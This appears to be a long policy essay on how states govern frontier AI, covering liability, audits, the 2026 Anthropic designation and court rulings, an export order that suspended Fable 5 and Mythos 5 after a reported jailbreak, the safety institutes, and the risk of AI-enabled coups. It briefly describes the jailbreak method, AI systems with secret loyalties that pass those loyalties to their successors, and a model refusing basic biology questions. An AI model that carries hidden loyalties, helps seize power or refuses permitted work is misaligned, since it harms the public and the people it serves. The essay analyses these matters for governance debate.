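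Liability gives developers less chance than licensing does to write the rules, since a court can judge whether a company took reasonable care. If the law also requires insurance, insurers have a reason to inspect the company, because they expect to pay for its accidents. Liability suits a follower of Nozick, who wants people who impose risks to compensate the victims. But compulsory insurance could be expensive for a start-up, and no insurer could pay for the ten million deaths in the earlier example. The Common Dreams essay therefore calls for liability and compensation funds as well as a licence, with personal liability for executives who override safety findings. Companies can also lobby for a limit on what they owe. Congress has limited the liability of nuclear operators since 1957.

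| Approach | Capture channel it closes or narrows | Capture channel it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the largest companies | Compliance costs that burden small competitors | Reliance on a few companies for expertise and staff |
| State-recognised private auditors | Officials' reliance on what developers tell them | Auditors who want to keep their clients |
| Mandatory audits | Companies' freedom to avoid outside checks | Choice of a lenient auditor, and costs for small companies if the law has no size limit |
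| Liability with insurance | Detailed rules written with the industry's help | Lobbying for limits on liability |

A legislature could combine these by requiring audits only for companies above the billion-dollar threshold and having the state assign the auditors and pay them from an industry fee. That would narrow three of the channels, although auditors could still hope to work for the developers later.

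Congress may require audits before it requires licences. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute's Londono (2026) expects any AI bill to need the approval of a president who prefers light regulation. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

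## What happened when the United States used these powers in 2026?

In 2026 the Trump administration excluded one AI developer from defence work, set up classified tests for new models, and made the same developer withdraw two models days after releasing them. Congress passed no new law for any of this. Officials relied on existing purchasing and export laws, an executive order, and, at least once, a request.

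### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a trusted military supplier until the end of 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

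In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

According to Fortune (2026), Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", and that Anthropic's limits could endanger operations and troops.

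In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the military makes military decisions, but argued that the law has not kept up with AI. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei also thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own.

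Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. Parnell was right that it is illegal if it means tapping telephones without a warrant, but a promise to obey the law offers much less protection if surveillance includes analysing purchased records. A defender of privacy would want Amodei's limit, but might prefer it to come from Congress, since a company can drop a contract term at any time.

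Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated his company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He refused publicly on 26 February.

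The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator, stopped using Claude within hours or days.

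Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned a military use of Claude that their contract allowed.

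Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and government lawyers later backed away from the claim that it could. Michael explained that the "approval role" was Anthropic's December offer to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called. Anthropic denied ever wanting a part in operational decisions, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation.

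### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law in question, section 3252, didn't apply to Anthropic. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

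Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin allowed the department to choose another supplier, but not to impose the wider bans.

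Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused for government users. Judge Gregory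 Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. It asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now count as a supply-chain risk too.

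The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that reading, because he made the threat conditional on the contract and issued it two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the two sides had been arguing in the press for weeks, and Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among its reasons. Government lawyers also told Lin that the department worried about secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, so signing might not have protected Anthropic. The evidence of retaliation looks stronger for the bans covering all agencies and contractors' private business than for the exclusion from defence systems, which a cautious buyer might have chosen anyway.

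On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the company can sell to civilian agencies, but the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

A libertarian can accept that the government, like any customer, may refuse to buy from a company. Telling other companies whom they may trade with is different, because it coerces people who had no part in the dispute. Anti-authoritarians will notice that officials used the state's buying power against a company that wouldn't remove a limit on surveilling citizens. Yet Hegseth did this without a chip register or a licensing agency, so refusing to build new capacity to govern AI would not have protected Anthropic, although it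 would have left officials with fewer other ways to pressure the company.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, while both lawsuits were pending. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but says that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Most of it is about defending government and private computers against attack. Section 3, on new AI models, gave officials 60 days to prepare two things.

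One was a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Officials would set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide which models qualify. The threshold would be based on capability, so a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations could be covered if it is good enough at hacking.

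The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under that section but doesn't change their powers under other laws, including export law. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't sue officials for breaking the order if they made the voluntary framework compulsory.

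The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a secret threshold, and that the public can't comment on it. A secret threshold also fails Hayek's test, because a company can't adjust its plans to a rule it isn't allowed to see. There is still a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability might show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. Ropes & Gray also warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected once most of an industry takes part.

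The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the scheme may be too weak. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may not be enough to find the dangers. The government would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which could attract attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, see major models before release. The order instead put an intelligence agency, the NSA, in charge of the decision. The NSA has relevant expertise, but its main work includes surveillance, which will make an anti-authoritarian uneasy.

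### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, but with more safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that researchers at Amazon used Fable to get information on carrying out a cyberattack, and that this led to the government's directive. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

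On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Under the Commerce Department's "deemed export" rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export.

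The order allowed Americans to keep using the models. But as ICTbusiness' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains, complying would have meant verifying every user's nationality. Anthropic had no immediate way to do that, so it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable a message about once a minute. It stopped working at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*).

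If Anthropic had already checked every user's passport, Americans could have kept their access, which is awkward for defenders of privacy. A government that often restricts models by nationality will push developers towards identity checks for ordinary users, even if it never passes a know-your-customer law.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. A demonstration of the method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

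Anthropic also said that its own staff, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It still expected some jailbreaks, so it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch them and did not offer zero data retention. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and outsiders couldn't check that claim without the government's evidence.

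On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. He wrote that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness Amazon had found, and Fable returned the next day. Some users then complained that Fable blocked basic biology questions. Anthropic admitted that it passed some routine coding work to an older, weaker model.

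### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

By late June the government's caution was also affecting OpenAI, which gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of American companies before releasing them widely in July. The Foundation for American Innovation attributed the limit to a government request, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". The difference matters because a company can challenge an order in court but has nothing to appeal if it agrees to a request. But after what had happened to Fable, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing a request might lead to an order.

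Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose the early access that let it test Fable.

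The administration has been more open about a separate agreement, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December and announced deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim for an independent board committee to meet and review their compliance. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet these dates.

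### Was this licensing?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued in a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June that the executive order claimed to set up voluntary testing but created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He cited the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. He also thought the administration didn't know what safety standards would satisfy it for a model as capable as Mythos. Ball published this argument before he joined OpenAI, which has a stake in the question, in July.

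GPT-5.6 fits the charge well, since OpenAI delayed a wide release although no published law required it to. The Fable case was closer to a product recall, because Anthropic released the model without a licence and then received a legally binding order. The executive order is also hard to blame for either event, because officials didn't finish its framework until August. The Congressional Research Service treats the suspension of Anthropic's models as a separate approach from the order's. Ball seems right that companies had begun to need approval, but the pressure probably came more from export law than from the order he criticised. If so, the disclaimer in section 3(c) gives companies little protection.

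The case for the government is that it faced a real security risk and acted quickly. Outside researchers had got past the safeguards of a model that, according to Anthropic, served hundreds of millions of people. If a hacker uses a model to find a way into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the model a month later doesn't help the hospital. Officials acted within three days of the release, while a formal hearing might have taken months. They lifted the order once Anthropic had made changes, and they could hardly have published the method for getting past the safeguards.

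The strength of this argument depends on whether Fable gave hackers much that they couldn't get elsewhere. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the shutdown deprived them of very little, because GPT-5.5 stayed online. Otherwise, the shutdown was worth 18 days without Fable. The new safeguards don't settle this, since a company that wanted its product back would have added them whether or not they were necessary. A follower of Nozick would object even if the officials were right, because the danger depended on hackers who had not yet chosen to do anything.

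### How the three interventions compare

| | Designation of Anthropic | Fable and Mythos directive | GPT-5.6 restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two purchasing laws, one of which survived in court | Export controls, in a new use | Apparently only a request |
| Reasons given | A four-page memo, after the announcements | A letter without details, and verbal evidence | No published standard |
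| Right of appeal | Yes, but slow | Narrow | Nothing to appeal |
| Duration | Still partly in force in November | 18 days | A few weeks at most |
| Equal treatment | Aimed at one company, which had refused terms others accepted | Aimed at one company, though rivals' models may have had similar abilities | Applied to a rival two weeks later |

The designation has the clearest legal basis, largely because the courts struck down the broadest bans and made the government explain itself. The public can therefore read Michael's memo and his emails. Nobody outside the negotiations can examine the directive in the same way, and the letter of 12 June is consistent with either an honest fear of a cyberattack or a wish to punish Anthropic again.

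A right of appeal helps less when the court takes too long to rule. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 purchasing law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic petitioned on 9 March and got its ruling 200 days later, but the department had allowed only 180 days for removing Claude from its systems. In April, the judges refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation until they ruled. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. In a post quoted by Fox News, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called that decision "a resounding victory for military readiness".

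Export orders are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions under that law from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies, though companies can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional. Anthropic negotiated over Fable and had the model back within three weeks. A company that compares those three weeks with 200 days in court will probably negotiate too, even if it thinks the order is unlawful. Officials can then get a model changed without a judge reviewing the changes.

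The record on equal treatment is mixed. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did, so he had a reason to treat the company differently as a supplier, but not to ban its other business. The June restriction on GPT-5.6 makes it less likely that officials were simply targeting Anthropic. But OpenAI limited its model before a wide release, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers already relied on. Without a published threshold, neither company could show that officials had applied the same standard to both.

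## Does a more expert state protect freedom or threaten it?

When officials made Anthropic withdraw Fable in June 2026, nobody outside the negotiations could tell how well the officials understood the flaw that worried them. With more expertise, they might have asked for a small repair instead of an order that ended up shutting the model down for everyone. They might also have found more reasons for concern. Of the four instruments, expertise looks the safest for liberty because it forces nobody to do anything by itself, but officials who know more will attempt more, and they may share what they know with people who would use it for other purposes.

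### Two institutes that depend on goodwill

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with recruiting skilled people although companies pay more. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years' funding at the present rate.

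The American equivalent is a small division of the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried in La Nación, the Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

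| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small office that has lost people |
| Annual budget | £66 million, before the new money | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Publication | Reports and free testing software | Stopped publishing its test reports by August 2026 |
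| Director | Henry de Zoete | Nobody permanent since July 2026 |

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The request interrupted the work of AISI, the best-funded institute of its kind, and British law gave it no way to insist on access. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI went back to testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country using someone else's technology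 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to models and to halt their deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's plan, under which ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence but not hold these powers, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

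Someone persuaded by Buchanan should like this separation, because the people who find a danger would gain no power by finding it. The separation does less to keep companies sharing information with AISI. At present an engineer can tell AISI about a weakness in a model without telling anyone who could punish her employer. If AISI had to pass its evidence to a regulator, the company's lawyers would want to review what she planned to say.

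### Do ignorant states act more bluntly?

Supporters of state expertise argue that officials who can't tell which data centre matters may close them all. Something similar happened on 22 October 2026, when governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect themselves after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An organisation that knew which of its servers were exposed could presumably have shut down fewer of them. Britain has had some success in gaining such knowledge. A central monitoring service helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

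American tax audits provide an older example. The tax authority often audits poor working families who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and these audits have fallen especially hard on Black single mothers. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) attributes this partly to a crude automated system, which selects these claims because its rules can process them, while the complicated returns of rich people need an expert. This fits Mann's view that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak against dominant groups. A more capable tax office could stop auditing many of these poor families and examine rich ones instead.

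But knowledge also makes intervention easier, so officials may intervene more often. Suppose an ignorant AI office panics once in ten years and closes 20 data centres to stop one dangerous project. Nineteen of its targets are innocent. An expert office acts 300 times over the same period and is right nine times out of ten, so it wrongs 30 companies. It is far more accurate but still does more harm to the innocent, though it may also prevent far more disasters.

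Some laws are tolerable only because officials can't enforce them fully. American drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, which is illegal, but police usually let it go. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that it had programmed to do the same under certain conditions. The road-safety regulator could find the practice in the software, whereas police never see most of the rolling stops that human drivers make. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make such complete enforcement possible in many other areas. They think this could have a benefit, since a legislature may fix a bad law once people feel its full force, but people caught before then will still be punished.

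Expertise also can't correct a blunt legal power. Officials restricted Fable by nationality because they used export law, and better engineers in the Commerce Department would have faced the same law. Knowledge doesn't ensure that anybody acts, either. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI system correctly identified fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed the companies didn't exist, but the department had no clear procedure for following up and often delayed. So the claim about blunt states is partly right. Expertise makes each decision more accurate, but the law and the office's habits determine how many decisions are made and how they affect people.

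### Scientists, spies and publication

Public institutes can't keep entirely away from intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. To judge a model's advice on making a biological weapon, for example, a tester must know what good advice would be. AISI's interim director in mid-2026 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. AISI is now working with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, on how to contain rogue AI agents.

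These ties worry anti-authoritarians because the same discovery can serve defence or attack. For years the US National Security Agency kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it could exploit. It told Microsoft only in early 2017, and soon afterwards an unknown group published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals and governments already had the tool by May 2017, when the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt about a third of the health trusts in England. An agency that learns that a new AI model can break into hospital software faces a similar choice between warning the hospitals and keeping quiet so that it can use the method abroad.

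A civilian institute that publishes its findings is less free to make that choice in secret. Other scientists can check its methods, and voters can see whether ministers ignored a warning. A company can compare its treatment with a rival's, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could do under the classified benchmarks of 2026. AISI publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and according to Computer Weekly, Narayan said it puts "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the debate.

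Publication has risks too, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would show others how to design one. But an institute can withhold the dangerous answers and still publish which dangers it tested, how the model scored and whether the developer fixed the problem. A classified evaluator could choose to do the same.

Civilian status alone guarantees little. CAISSI belongs to a civilian department, yet Congress has had to ask why it stopped publishing. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The administration also planned to move three senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring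 the centre money and influence. Both could be right, since officials may listen most to an adviser they control.

In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statutory centre is harder for a president to close. For someone who worries about liberty, a duty to publish would matter at least as much as the funding.

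### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a free society in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) as one where the state and the rest of society are both strong. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. A despotic Leviathan is strong enough to suppress everyone else. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect rights. Liberty survives in the narrow space between them, where the state can enforce the law and people are organised well enough to control the state.

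Acemoglu and Robinson think that a weak state does not leave people free. The Tiv of Nigeria brought down anyone who became too powerful, often by accusing them of witchcraft. This prevented tyranny, but it also trapped people in customs that left little room to live differently. Acemoglu and Robinson think that a state can safely become more capable as long as society's ability to check it also grows, and that each must keep pace with the other.

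Bullock and colleagues apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch camera feeds continuously, predict what individuals will do and enforce every rule. But private groups could also use it to hide money, invent false identities or coordinate on a scale that overwhelms the authorities. The state would keep improving its surveillance, and people would keep finding new ways to evade it.

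AI may also weaken the public without anyone in government seeking more power. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy spread, because large workforces could organise and were hard to suppress. A government that needs its people to work, fight and pay taxes has to give them something in return. If machines do most of the work, striking will give people little leverage.

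The corridor is hard to use for prediction. Nobody can measure how wide it is or where a country stands in it, and anyone can explain a collapse of freedom afterwards by saying the country had left it. Critics made the same complaint about the term "state capacity". Still, the idea suggests a practical test for any new power, which is whether people outside the executive become stronger too. By that standard the United States has been careless for decades. In 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists had advised members of both parties, and money for experts in the executive does little for a legislature that can't check their work.

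### Private domination and the AI-enabled coup

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan argued that if the British state can't exercise meaningful control over the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents. Libertarians usually assume the opposite, that a weaker state leaves people freer. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Control by the state isn't the same as control by the people, but British voters would find foreign companies no easier to control if the state gave up.

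Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how far private or official domination could go. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking. Such AI does not exist yet, and they leave open how many people would want to misuse it. They name three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** Dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. A leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal to him alone no longer needs their cooperation.
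- **Secret loyalties.** A company's chief executive could have AI systems build successors that secretly serve him. The successors could pass the loyalty on to later generations, and some of those might end up controlling military robots.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or hack into a country's military.

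The scale matters because coups normally need many helpers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion artificial workers. Even the lowest figure is not far below the 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could run between about 120 and 1.2 million workers. Because this range is so wide, nobody can say how large a data centre must be to become a political danger.

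Several of the proposed remedies require an expert state. Governments would oversee frontier developers more closely and build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. They would require developers to audit models for secret loyalties, protect the models even from senior executives, share information about how they use their compute, and give several independent groups access to the best systems. The other remedies restrain the state itself. Government AI should not serve a political party, the military should buy from more than one supplier, and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

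Davidson and colleagues also want developers to build rules against helping with coups into their models and government contracts. They think a leader acting alone can't remove such terms if they are technically enforced. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War makes that look optimistic, because Secretary Hegseth couldn't delete Anthropic's terms but could exclude the company from defence systems. A developer that trains a model to refuse orders during a coup could face the same charge of manipulation that the D.C. Circuit accepted against Anthropic. It would have a better answer than Anthropic did, because the department asked for "all lawful uses" and a coup is not lawful, but someone would still have to decide during the crisis which orders were lawful.

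In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar accepted that government supervision of AI companies might make a company coup less likely while making it easier for officials to abuse their position. Even audits for secret loyalties have this drawback, because a well-meaning company might have hidden a way to switch off its models if a government used them to seize power, and a thorough audit would find it. She favours giving several branches of government the best AI systems, so that a court or a legislature could keep up with the executive.

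For a republican, this is a strong case for public expertise, since a company that could overpower the state would dominate everyone in it. An anti-authoritarian can accept most of it too, but heads of state and military officials appear alongside company leaders among the most likely plotters. If the experts all work for the president, their advice could help a president who wanted to seize power.

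### When controls could cause the catastrophe

Some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously still oppose severe controls on chips. They argue that the harm from a delay depends on how it is enforced, whereas supporters of a slowdown often present a choice between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. Holding back AI worldwide would require control over almost all advanced chips, perhaps for decades. Whoever had that control would hold both the means of enforcement and a resource that the whole economy had come to depend on. Many democracies have weakened in recent years, and a leader who wanted to stay in office permanently would find such control very useful. Advanced AI could then help that leader suppress every later attempt at reform.

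Hospitals, film studios and weapons designers can all use the same AI chips, so an inspector who wants to permit only safe uses has to learn what the users are doing. Supporters of strict controls often compare chips with uranium, which governments have monitored for decades without becoming tyrannies. But uranium in large quantities is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can check that it goes to power stations without anyone having to watch what people do with the electricity.

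The argument against severe controls can succeed even if they prevent more catastrophes than they cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 5%. The total chance of disaster falls from 11% to 9%. The controls are worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if permanent tyranny is more than one and a half times as bad as extinction, which it might well be. In that case, the four percentage points of added tyranny risk outweigh the six points of extinction risk avoided.

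The argument's weak point is its assumption that the danger of tyranny stays at 1% if the state does nothing. If Davidson and colleagues are right, uncontrolled development could let a company or a general seize power, and some controls would then lower both risks. But they also recommend against a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The dangers of severe controls and of AI-enabled coups are therefore both reasons not to put the best AI under one authority.

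The objection to severe controls also doesn't apply to everything a government might do. Someone who makes it can accept export rules and identity checks for very large customers, and has little reason to object to a testing institute that can only request access to each model. The objection applies much more naturally to Plan A, which includes joint control of the world's new chips.

### What China's government has done with AI

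The best evidence that a government can use AI to hold on to power comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, compares 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, found in a database of news reports, with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

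Showing that the cameras worked is harder, since nobody can count protests that never happened. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and can't be influenced by police purchases. Weather that favoured protest produced less additional unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. This is good indirect evidence, though those places may also have hired more police or improved their intelligence gathering in other ways.

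The purchases helped the industry as well. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software products in the two years afterwards than before, and some of that software was for ordinary customers. In this case, government spending on control funded innovation, which gave the government better tools, contrary to the common claim that repression stifles innovation and so makes autocracies fall behind. The study shows that local officials bought AI soon after people protested, as an anti-authoritarian would predict. It doesn't show that a democracy would do the same, because China's courts, press and elections could not stop the purchases.

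China also supervises AI models with familiar-looking instruments. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept the filing before it launches the service, so the requirement is close to a licence, though it is called a filing. The administration had listed 302 such services by the end of 2024.

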